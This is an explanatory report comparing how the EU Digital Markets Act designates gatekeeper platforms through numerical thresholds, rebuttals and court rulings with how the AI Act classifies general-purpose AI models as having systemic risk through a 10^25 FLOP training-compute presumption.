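# The EU Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper thresholds as a model for designating AI by training compute

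## How the Digital Markets Act decides who is a gatekeeper

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 European Union law, places extra duties on a small number of very large digital platforms. The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) does something similar for the most capable AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the regulator in both cases. It has to find the few firms that should carry the extra duties, and do so quickly and in a way that the firms can predict. Its official decision to place a named firm, service or model under these duties is called a designation.

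EU lawmakers chose to sort AI models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the firm shows that it is wrong in its case.

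The DMA used the same method for platforms two years earlier. Its gatekeepers are firms that the Commission has designated for controlling an important route between businesses and their customers. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023), gatekeepers must let users uninstall pre-installed apps, may not rank their own products above those of rivals, and can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. There are many candidates for designation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) put the number of online platforms in Europe at over 10,000, most of them small or medium-sized businesses.

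### The three requirements and their numbers

Only a firm that provides a "core platform service" can become a gatekeeper. The law lists ten: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Video streaming is not on the list, so a streaming company with a hundred million subscribers is not covered.

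Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three requirements, all of which a firm must meet, with numerical thresholds for each.

| Requirement | Threshold that stands for it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or an average market value of at least €75 billion; and the same core platform service in at least three member states | Turnover: each of the last three financial years. Market value: the last financial year |
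| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | In the EU, 45 million or more active end users a month, and 10,000 or more active business users a year | The last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | The same user numbers | Each of the last three financial years |

Turnover and market value are measured across the whole corporate group, including every company under common control, while users are counted for each service separately. A conglomerate can therefore pass the financial test through its hardware sales, for example, and needs only one service with 45 million users to pass the rest.

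A firm that meets all the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper, though it may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission may also designate a firm that misses a threshold, after a qualitative assessment of its position. This qualitative route matters most for newcomers. A firm can satisfy the third requirement if it will foreseeably become entrenched soon, but no threshold measures that prospect, and three years of past user figures cannot identify a service that became popular only in the past year.

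### Why the Commission wanted numbers at all

Before the DMA, the Commission relied mainly on competition law to restrain powerful platforms, above all Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. To use Article 102, the Commission first has to define a market. For example, it must decide whether a marketplace competes with all online shops or only with other marketplaces, and whether the market is one country or the whole EU. It then has to prove that the firm dominates that market and that a particular practice is an abuse. It does this case by case, after the conduct has begun. Investigations have tended to last two years or more, and in markets where each new user makes a service more attractive to the next, a leading firm's position can become irreversible in that time.

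The European Commission also argued that even a fast Article 102 procedure would miss some gatekeeper practices, because a gatekeeper need not be dominant in the legal sense and its practices might have no demonstrable effect within a clearly defined market. Most of the large platforms disagreed in the public consultation. Critics of the plan said that the gatekeeper concept was too broad, that the Commission should assess firms individually, and that Article 102 already allowed it to act.

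The lawmakers sided with the Commission. The recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) direct the Commission to discard any argument about market definition or the efficiencies of a firm's behaviour when it decides on designation. Nor does the Commission consider whether the firm is dominant. These exclusions are the main reason designation is fast, because they leave the Commission with a handful of figures to check, most of which the firm knows before the Commission does.

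The thresholds measure size, although the law's underlying concern is dependence, meaning businesses that can reach their customers only through one platform. Two services with 50 million users each get the same result under the test, even if one service's users constantly shop around and the other's never leave. The Commission considered more direct measures, including how many people use several rival services and how often innovative competitors enter the market, but dropped them because it wanted objective quantities. It also considered the "significant market power" test from telecoms regulation, but found it a poor fit for the variety of platform business models.

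### Where these particular numbers came from

The recitals explain each threshold. High EU turnover together with a large user base indicates that a firm is good at making money from its users. High market value indicates that investors expect it to become good at this, even if its revenue is low now, and also gives it the means to buy potential rivals. The Act therefore accepts either turnover or market value. The EU based the market-value threshold on the average value of the largest listed companies in the EU. It based the end-user threshold of 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's roughly 450 million people, on a substantial share of the population. The Act treats three years of high user numbers as a sign of entrenchment, on the theory that a position held that long is probably hard to contest.

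None of this explains why the turnover threshold is €7.5 billion rather than, say, €6 billion. The Commission seems to have chosen it partly by looking at how many firms different thresholds would catch. Its staff compared a narrow design, which required at least two core platform services and would have caught some five to seven firms, with a wider design that required one and would have caught ten to fifteen. They also tested a turnover threshold of €1 billion, which would have caught more than 25 firms, including what they judged to be too many false positives.

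The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of the Digital Markets Act assessment in November 2020. In December it approved a rewritten version with reservations. In one of them, it asked why a single set of thresholds would be a reliable trigger across such different services, and why the Commission did not need to investigate each firm. The Commission replied in its *Impact Assessment Report Annexes* (2020) that new data had led it to adjust the values slightly without changing how many firms they caught, so small variations hardly mattered. It added that a market investigation would be available where there was doubt about applying the thresholds.

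This reply establishes less than the Board asked for, because it shows only that the list of firms is stable, and a stable list can still be wrong. Stability is still useful, because it suggests a wide gap between the biggest platforms and everyone else. If a threshold falls inside such a gap, its exact position makes little difference and few firms have a reason to dispute it.

In negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws, then raised the financial thresholds somewhat from the Commission's draft, which had set them at €6.5 billion of turnover and €65 billion of market value. They left the user thresholds unchanged and added web browsers and virtual assistants to the original list of eight services.

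In the form that became law, one qualifying service is enough, as in the Commission's wider design. Yet the list has come out as short as the narrow design would have made it. An overview by the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* page, current to November 2025, counts seven gatekeepers with 23 core platform services between them. (The comparison is rough, since a count of designations leaves out any firm that met the thresholds and then rebutted the presumption.)

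The Commission can adjust the method of measurement through delegated acts, which are rules that change or supplement details of an EU law under powers the law grants. The recitals rule out using these acts to change the thresholds themselves. Changing the €7.5 billion threshold therefore requires a new law, and until one passes, inflation lowers its real value a little every year.

### Who counts as a user

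The DMA's threshold of 45 million users depends on what counts as a user, and firms do the counting themselves, so the Act's Annex sets out a method. It counts unique users. A person who opens a service forty times in a month counts once for that month, and a business counts once for the year. Someone who uses two of a firm's services counts once for each.

If people log in to the service, the firm must supply figures from logged-in use, since these are least likely to count one person with a phone and a laptop as two people. If people can also use the service without logging in, the firm must also supply a figure that counts those users, for instance from internet addresses or cookies. The monthly number is an average over "the largest part of the financial year", which lets a firm leave out an unusual month, such as one with an unforeseen spike in traffic, but not the Christmas sale, because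 that happens every year.

What makes a user "active" differs from service to service, and the bar is generally low:

- On a marketplace, an end user is anyone who logged in, searched, clicked or scrolled at least once in the month. A business user is one that had an item listed or concluded a sale during the year.
- For a search engine, one query makes an end user. Every business whose website is in the index is a business user, whether or not it has ever dealt with the search company.
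- For an operating system, end users are people with a device that was active or received an update that month, and business users are the developers who published or updated software for it that year.

Under these definitions, a general search engine will pass 10,000 business users almost automatically, so whether it meets both user thresholds depends on its number of end users. For a marketplace selling expensive industrial goods, the number of business users could easily be the deciding figure instead.

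When a firm lacks exact user counts, the European Union accepts the best available approximation, but the firm must explain its method and any risk of over- or under-counting. If the Commission doubts the figures, it can require data based on another metric. The Act's Annex does not give firms a legal basis for tracking people just to count them.

A firm might try to stay under the user threshold by splitting one service into two. A marketplace with 50 million users might become an electronics site and a clothing site with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids firms to segment or split their services by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means in order to avoid the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a firm that does so. Under the Annex, different domain names or different countries do not by themselves make services separate. But services that people use for different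 purposes do count separately, even when they are of the same kind, so a firm could defend a split by arguing plausibly that the two services have different purposes. The ban applies only if the firm split the service in order to avoid the thresholds, which is harder to establish than a user count.

### The timetable, and a worked example

Once a firm meets all the thresholds, it has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to decide whether to designate the firm. If the firm does not notify and fails to answer a formal request for information, the Commission can designate it using the information available. The decision lists each of the firm's core platform services that is an important gateway, and the firm has six months from that listing to comply with the main duties.

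The first round kept to this schedule. The DMA began to apply on 2 May 2023, and firms notified the Commission by early July. On 6 September, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, which had until March 2024 to comply. The process took ten months from the DMA's application to the compliance deadline, considerably less than a typical competition case.

The Commission must review every gatekeeper's status at least once every three years and look for new gatekeepers at least once a year. It can also reopen a decision at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the original information was wrong. A gatekeeper that falls to 44 million users does not automatically lose its status. Under the recitals, the Commission should amend a decision only if the new facts change the overall assessment. The gatekeeper's duties continue during the review.

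A hypothetical online marketplace operates in five member states. It has €6 billion of EU turnover, an average market value of €90 billion, 50 million monthly end users and 14,000 yearly business users. It first reaches these figures in 2026 and stays at them afterwards.

| Test | The marketplace | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years | €6 billion | Not met | Not met |
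| *or* market value of €75 billion in the last year | €90 billion | Met | Met |
| Same service in three member states | Five | Met | Met |
| 45 million end users in the last year | 50 million | Met | Met |
| 10,000 business users in the last year | 14,000 | Met | Met |
| Both user numbers in each of three years | Since 2026 | Not met | Met |
| **Presumed a gatekeeper?** | | **No** | **Yes** |

At the end of 2027 the firm does not have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still open a qualitative assessment. At the end of 2028 the presumption applies. If the firm's financial year is the calendar year, it must notify by the end of February 2029 and can expect a decision around mid-May. It must then comply by around mid-November, nearly four years after its first qualifying year began.

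Small changes to the figures can alter the result. If end users had averaged 44 million in 2027, the three-year run would have started again in 2028 and the presumption could not apply before the end of 2030. If the average market value had fallen to €70 billion in 2028, the presumption would not apply at the end of that year, because turnover of €6 billion is too low to meet the alternative test. The same fall in market value in 2026 would have made no difference.

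## Correcting the thresholds: rebuttals, designations below the line and court rulings

The Commission made its first designations in September 2023, covering six firms and 22 of their services. It added Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, in April 2024 and a seventh firm, the travel company Booking, in May. Any numerical threshold can catch a service that controls little or miss one that controls a lot. The DMA corrects the first error through rebuttals and the second through qualitative designations.

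In *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act*, Bostoen and Monti (2025) reviewed the Commission's first 34 decisions on whether to designate a service. The Commission designated 24 services and declined to designate ten. Only iPadOS was designated without meeting the thresholds, so about three in ten of the 33 services that met them were not designated, a high share for a procedure that the Act describes as exceptional.

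### Rebutting the presumption

A firm must make its case when it notifies the Commission that it has met the thresholds. Under Article 3(5), it has to give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its service nevertheless fails one of the three underlying requirements: significant impact, important gateway, or entrenched position. Within the usual 45 working days, the Commission can respond in one of three ways:

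- It can reject the arguments and designate the firm, if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption.
- It can open a market investigation, if they do. It aims to finish within five months.
- It can accept the arguments at once, if they already show clearly and comprehensively that the service is not an important gateway.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that hear challenges to Commission decisions, has held that "manifestly" requires "a high degree of plausibility", so raising doubts is not enough. The Act's recitals suggest that arguments should relate directly to the thresholds, for example by showing how narrowly a service passed them, but the Court also allowed qualitative evidence, apart from the excluded arguments about market definition and efficiencies.

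Bostoen and Monti point out that firms still face a practical difficulty, because the best way to show that a service is unimportant is to compare it with its rivals, and a firm knows far more about its own users than about anyone else's. The Commission can collect rivals' data in an investigation, but the firm must first persuade it to open one.

Nine of the ten successful rebuttals appear below. The tenth was for TikTok's advertising service.

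| Service | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Outlook.com | Accepted at once, September 2023 | Email runs on open standards, so users can write to customers of any other provider |
| Samsung's browser | Accepted at once, September 2023 | Less than 5% of page views, and declining; reliance on Google's browser engine and Android |
| Microsoft's Edge browser | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 | Less than 5% of page views, against 60% for Chrome and 20% for Safari |
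| Microsoft's Bing search engine | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 | Less than 5% of queries and clicks, against over 90% for Google |
| Apple's iMessage | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 | Far fewer users than WhatsApp or Messenger, and lighter use; very few users of its business version |
| Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after investigation, February 2024 | Much lower revenue than the three designated rivals |
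| X's advertising service | Accepted at once, May 2024 | Limited and declining use |
| X's social network | Accepted after investigation, October 2024 | Not an important gateway; the press release gave few reasons |

The Commission later accepted Apple's arguments for Apple Ads and Apple Maps as well.

Most of these services escaped designation because they were used little compared with their rivals. The user threshold doesn't measure how heavily people use a service, but the Commission considered this in the rebuttals. Bostoen and Monti observe that services with a share of use below 10% seem to escape designation, whereas Safari, with 20%, did not. This amounts to an unwritten second threshold and comes close to the market-share analysis that the DMA was supposed to avoid, although the Commission speaks of "scale of use" rather than market share. Opera, which makes a competing browser,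 went to court in July 2024 to get Edge designated.

Email is the main exception. Gmail was large, but email runs on open standards that no gatekeeper controls, so Gmail's size gave Google little control over whom its users could reach. Few other services are likely to succeed with this argument, because few run on such standards.

The Commission designated Facebook Marketplace in 2023 despite Meta's argument that the service was for private sellers, not businesses. In April 2025, at Meta's request, the Commission withdrew the designation. Meta had acted against commercial selling on Marketplace, which had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The withdrawal reduced the number of designated services from 24 to 23.

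The General Court later annulled Marketplace's original designation, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). The court upheld Messenger's designation, which Meta had challenged in the same case. The judgment came in June 2026, 33 months after the designation. By then Marketplace had spent about 13 months under the full duties, from March 2024 until the Commission removed it, so a wrongful designation can burden a firm even if it eventually wins in court.

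### Designating services below the thresholds

Article 3(8) sets out the qualitative route. The firm must still meet all three underlying requirements, and the Commission must consider whichever of these factors are relevant:

- the firm's size and position, and the service's numbers of business users and end users
- network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join, and advantages from data
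- economies of scale and scope
- lock-in, including the cost of switching
- a conglomerate structure or vertical integration, which can let a firm subsidise one service from another
- other structural features of the business or service.

The Commission must also take account of foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger. It aims to finish this kind of investigation within 12 months. No presumption applies, so the Commission has to build the case itself, although it can rely on the facts available if a firm persistently refuses to cooperate.

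**iPadOS** was the first service that the Commission designated this way. It fell short of the thresholds partly because the Commission counted its users separately from those of the iPhone's iOS. Apple had argued that the two were separate operating systems, listing 30 functions that only one of them had, and the Commission agreed. In contrast, the Commission treated Google's Android as one system across phones and tablets, as Google had asked, because developers follow largely the same process for both.

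Apple had too few iPad users to trigger the presumption, but the number grew between 2020 and 2022 and was similar to the number of Android tablet users. The Commission also looked at how much app developers depended on the iPad. One in three developers made 80% of their tablet-app revenue on it, and iPad users spent 2.5 times as much on in-app purchases as Android users. Most developers who responded said they supported at most two operating systems. This made it hard for a third tablet system to attract apps, and without apps it could not attract users. The investigation took just under eight months.

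The cloud services Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure miss the DMA's user thresholds, although their owners easily pass the financial thresholds and are already gatekeepers for other services. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced an investigation into each service and a third into whether the DMA's rules work for cloud computing.

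In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be designated. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) describes AWS as the largest cloud service in the EU and Azure as the second-largest. It cites their turnover, their lead over competitors in capacity and investment, high switching costs, and their many years at the top of the market. It adds that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of that demand within their own ecosystems.

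Neither firm accepts this. Amazon, which has an interest in the outcome, has argued that applying the DMA to cloud computing would regulate away European competitiveness (The Next Web, 2026). The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomed the preliminary view in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* and urged the Commission to confirm it quickly.

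Manganelli (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a paper for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The DMA was designed for platforms that connect businesses with their customers. A cloud provider is more like a supplier. It sells computing power to a business, which uses it to make a product and sells that product itself. Manganelli argues that neither the user thresholds nor the "important gateway" requirement fits this arrangement.

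If that is right, AWS and Azure differ from iPadOS, whose user numbers were rising towards the threshold. A cloud provider could dominate its market for decades without ever having 45 million end users of the relevant kind. The qualitative route allows the Commission to designate a service below the threshold, but every designation must still meet the gateway requirement. The Commission says that AWS and Azure meet it, but its published summary contains much more about businesses being locked in to the two services than about how those businesses reach their customers through them. A designation would probably be most open to challenge in court on this requirement.

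The Commission has also missed its 12-month target, which expired on 18 November 2026. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a decision was in draft. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed Reuters sources expected the designations but that the Commission had not announced them. Even when it works, the qualitative route is several times slower than the 45-working-day procedure for firms above the thresholds.

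Article 17(4) lets the Commission impose only some of the duties on a firm that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, and only where they are appropriate and necessary to stop the firm from becoming entrenched by unfair means. For example, the firm might have to let businesses advertise better offers elsewhere, or let users take their data with them. The Commission cannot use this provision to ban the firm from ranking its own products above those of rivals. This lighter regime would suit a fast-growing service for which the full duties might be premature, but the Commission did not use it for any of the services described here.

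### The ByteDance and Apple judgments

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, brought the first case about designation to reach judgment. Its EU turnover was too low to meet the financial test, but it qualified because its estimated worldwide value was well above the threshold. ByteDance argued that this value came mostly from its business in China and showed little about its impact on the EU. The Commission replied that the low EU turnover was irrelevant.

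In July 2024 the General Court ruled that the Commission had made a legal error. A firm that meets only the market-value test can cite its low turnover as evidence against the presumption, because turnover and market value indicate different things. ByteDance still lost, because it did not show why its worldwide value would not help it in Europe. It also claimed that cultural and regulatory barriers held it back abroad, but this was hard to reconcile with TikTok's growth.

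That growth also undermined ByteDance's claim that TikTok was a challenger to Meta rather than a gatekeeper. TikTok had more than 125 million EU users in 2022, about half as many as Facebook or Instagram. The Court accepted that TikTok was a challenger when it entered the EU market in 2018, but found that it had since consolidated its position. The judges also criticised the Commission for not fully engaging with ByteDance's argument that it lacked a wider ecosystem of services, and for concluding that it had one without first giving the firm a chance to respond. Neither criticism changed the result. Bostoen and Monti reasonably conclude that the Court was not simply deferring to the Commission.

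Apple's case was partly about whether its app stores count as one service. Apple said that it ran five, one for each type of device. If the Commission had agreed, only the iPhone store would have met the thresholds. On 8 July 2026 the General Court (2026) dismissed Apple's challenges over the App Store and iOS. The judges agreed with the Commission that the different versions of the App Store are a single service, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge*.

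Apple also argued that some of the duties on gatekeepers were illegal. The Court refused to consider this, because the duties were neither the legal basis for the designation nor directly connected to it. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for free software and supports the interoperability duty, acknowledges that the Court did not rule on the substance of that duty. A firm that thinks a duty is unlawful will therefore need to challenge it in a separate case.

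The Court also declined to hear Apple's challenge over iMessage. The Commission had classified iMessage as a core platform service but then decided not to designate it (SCL, *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*, 2026).

### Do the thresholds measure the right thing?

Many critics object that the thresholds confuse size with control over access. Some scholars have proposed exempting platforms whose users on both sides "multi-home", or use several competing services at once, because neither side then depends on any one platform.

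The Court rejected this argument in the ByteDance case. It said that a platform has to be an important channel to customers but does not have to be the only one, and that video creators may post on several networks because they need to be on all of them. It also said that if gatekeepers had to have users who used no other platform, almost no social network would qualify, even though social networks are on the Act's list. This last argument is weak because, as Bostoen and Monti note, the Commission does not have to designate a gatekeeper in every category, and TikTok's rapid rise could just as well mean that social networking is open to competition.

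The Commission had a better answer in its evidence that some younger users spent much more time on TikTok than on other networks, and that some creators used other networks mainly to advertise their TikTok accounts. Businesses that want to reach those people may well depend on TikTok, even if most of its users also have Instagram. But the Commission has not said how large such a group must be, or how strongly it must prefer one platform, so a firm cannot easily predict whether this argument will defeat its rebuttal.

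Designation may also protect the biggest firms from the next biggest. A designated challenger faces limits on how it uses data, which the incumbents did not face while they were growing. Microsoft made a similar point about Bing. If Bing were designated, Microsoft would have to offer Edge users a choice of search engines, and many would presumably choose Google. The Commission refused to consider the argument because it concerned the effects of designation rather than the characteristics of the service. The Commission decided on other grounds not to designate Bing, but it did designate TikTok, and the DMA gives it little room to weigh this risk.

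The financial threshold is an even rougher measure of control over access. When the Commission assessed X, it counted all the companies Elon Musk controls as one group, so the value of SpaceX, a rocket company, counted towards the threshold for a social network. The Commission decided not to designate X because it had limited importance as a gateway. In practice, the Commission separates gatekeepers from other firms mostly by user numbers and rebuttals, and the financial threshold mainly excludes small companies.

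Other critics, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complain that the thresholds single out American firms. The association is a trade body whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, all of which would benefit from a narrower law. All seven gatekeepers except ByteDance do belong to American groups, counting Booking, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent company.

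The individual decisions offer little evidence that the Commission treats American firms more harshly than others. Eight of the ten services that avoided designation in the first 34 decisions were American. ByteDance argued unsuccessfully that it lacked a strong ecosystem. The same argument helped Samsung and Microsoft, though TikTok was also much more important in its category than their services were in theirs.

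The complaint is stronger against the design of the law, because the list of services leaves out music streaming, which the Swedish company Spotify leads. The cloud investigations may add to the suspicion. In the June 2026 announcement, the European Commission quoted one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, on the need to secure Europe's "tech sovereignty", which is not one of the factors in Article 3(8). The preliminary findings, however, rely on market position, investment and lock-in, and the Commission would have to defend any designation on those grounds.

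## How the AI Act classifies models by training compute

Like the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act combines a rebuttable presumption based on a numerical threshold with a qualitative route to designation, but it applies them to individual AI models instead of firms. General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Act classifies the most capable or far-reaching of them as models with systemic risk. Their providers (the firms that develop models and put them on the EU market) must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers of open-source models also lose an exemption from some documentation duties if their model is classified this way.

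### From the presumption to the published list

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind.

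Providers would struggle to apply such a standard by themselves, so the Act relies on the presumption at 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations). That number does not change automatically as the standard does. According to *Recital 111*, it should be adjusted over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, but it cannot change the DMA's thresholds that way.

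Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the requirement, because they allocate computing power well before they use it. The Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

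A model with high-impact capabilities enters the systemic-risk class by law, without being designated, and its provider's duties start at that moment. If the provider fails to notify it, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification. It has to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model is much less capable than the most advanced models, using benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. This may be easier than a rebuttal under the DMA, because developers publish many benchmark scores, while firms rarely have their rivals' user data. However, a provider that notifies before training can offer only forecasts.

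The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model harmless. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the measures are part of how the provider must address them. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer, so even a provider with a strong case could have to meet the full duties for months. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

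The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold by applying the criteria in Annex XIII, which law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces. These include a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), its training data, the compute used to train it, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The Commission also considers test results, autonomy, access to tools, and how many people and businesses use the model. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

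A provider can ask for reassessment of such a designation after six months, if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 contains no similar procedure for a model that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold and has since fallen far behind the most advanced models. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

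### Which operations count

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute for training that changes the model's parameters, whether in pre-training or later fine-tuning. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges two models, it must add together the compute that went into both.

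Providers can leave out:

- evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, even if the staff learned something from them
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

The last exclusion could let a firm train a very large model, distil it into a small one, and count little of the large model's compute towards the small one. The guidelines partly prevent this by treating everything the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. But they do not explain how this rule and the exclusion apply together when a provider distils its own model, so it is unclear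 whether the small model would be in the class.

Providers may estimate compute in either of two ways. One is to track the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

The Commission gives the example of a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, it estimates the total at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 to 24 days.

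The other way is to work from the model's design. For many language models, a simple approximation is enough:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The formula multiplies by six because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. It applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count would overestimate the compute.

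Either way, the estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is slightly above 10^25, and two careful providers with identical models could produce estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. It chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The model's capabilities take priority over its compute, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model can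 also qualify with less than 10^23 FLOP.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider plans a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. The provider knows this before training starts and has two weeks to notify the Commission.

A second model has 70 billion parameters and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The provider then improves the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, having it attempt problems and reinforcing the approaches that score well. If this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP that count towards the threshold, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

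The guidelines support adding the two figures, since later training by the same provider belongs to the same model and any compute that updates its parameters counts. If the provider had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it should have notified before pre-training. However, if 5 × 10^23 of the 4 × 10^24 was used for evaluations and for training a reward model, the total that counts would be 9.8 × 10^24, and the provider would not have to notify.

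The timing of the extra training may also matter. The Commission counts training throughout a model's life, including after release, but the recital refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". A provider whose model crossed the threshold only through an update after release could contest the Commission's reading in court.

### When another firm modifies the model

The Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm would then have to notify the Commission, because a modified version of a model with systemic risk is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

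Often the modifying firm does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. The cutoff is then a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, a firm that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model becomes a provider if it doesn't know the original figure, but not if it does.

The rule can also leave a model above the compute threshold without a responsible provider. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. But the first firm stayed below it, and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the modification was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative. In 2025 it expected few modifications to reach a third and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

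### The two procedures compared

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the class | A firm, for one or more listed services | A model |
| Figures used | Past turnover, market value and users, over one to three years | Compute already used or expected |
| How it enters | By Commission decision | By law if it has high-impact capabilities; otherwise by Commission decision |
| Deadline to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
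| Commission's deadline | 45 working days; longer targets for investigations | None in Article 52 |
| When the duties start | Six months after the service is listed | At once |
| What a rebuttal must show | The service fails one of the three underlying requirements | The model does not present systemic risks |
| Duties during a rebuttal | Not yet in force | In force |
| Splitting | Article 13 forbids it | No ban in Articles 51 or 52; the guidelines treat all development from one pre-training run as one model |

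The AI Act imposes duties faster than the Digital Markets Act and gives a provider less protection while it argues its case. This may be partly because a gatekeeper builds its position over years, while a new model can pose its full risks on the day of release. Splitting is also less useful for avoiding the compute threshold. A platform can divide its users between two websites, but a developer that trains two half-sized models does not get the abilities of one large model from either. Distillation and compute that falls outside the count are better ways to stay under the threshold.

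The DMA and the AI Act have very similar rebuttal clauses, which let a firm submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the numerical test, it should escape the consequences. The Commission's guidelines add a test of whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. That phrase is in the DMA but not in Article 52 of the AI Act, which only requires the provider to substantiate its arguments and demonstrate its point. If the EU courts read "manifestly" as they did in the ByteDance case, a provider's arguments would need a high degree of plausibility to pass the Commission's test, but the provider could reply that the AI Act does not contain that test.

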